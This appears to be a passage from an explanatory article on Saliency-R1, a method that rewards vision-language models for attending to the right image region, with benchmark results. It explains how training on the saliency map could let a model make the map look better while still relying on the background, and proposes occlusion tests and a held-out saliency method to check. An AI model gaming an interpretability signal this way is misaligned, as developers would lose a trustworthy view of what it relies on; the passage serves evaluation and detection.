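| Original | 19.3% | 24.5% |
| After training on worked examples | 23.7% | 29.0% |
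| Reinforcement learning without the saliency reward | 25.3% | 32.6% |
| Saliency-R1 | 30.1% | 38.6% |

The third row is the most useful comparison because it shows that the saliency reward added about 5 and 6 percentage points. Saliency-R1 also answered questions better, scoring 1.5% higher on average across nine benchmarks than the version without this reward. Its accuracy on questions about charts was 88.2%, compared with 84.0% for the original model, but on MMBench, a general benchmark, it scored 81.8%, compared with the original's 82.8%. A version trained on the saliency reward alone, with no reward for correct answers, came within 0.6% of the full method's average. Looking in the right place therefore seems to help these models answer correctly.

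The table is weaker evidence about what the models depend on, because it uses the same map that training rewarded. The score could rise without any change in that dependence. Suppose a patch inside the box contributes 1 to an answer and the background contributes 3, so the saliency reward is 0.25. An earlier layer could copy the background information into the patch. If the model then reads everything from that patch, the box contributes 4 and the background 0. The saliency reward rises to 1, but the answer depends on the background as much as before.

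The results contain no evidence that this happened, and the better answers suggest that at least some of the change was real. But the map passed its main accuracy test before it became a training target. Gong and colleagues removed the most salient pixels from images and measured how much less likely the 3-billion-parameter model's original answer became. Removing the top 5% of pixels had a larger effect with their map than with the six alternatives they tested. This supports using the map on the original model, but training could have weakened the link between the map and what the model actually relies on in the image.

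Developers could check this by covering the background in new images and comparing how much that changes the model's answers before and after training. If the map shows far less attention to the background but covering it changes the answers as much as before, the model has learned to produce a better-looking map while still relying on the background. A second saliency method would provide another check, as long as it is never used in training.
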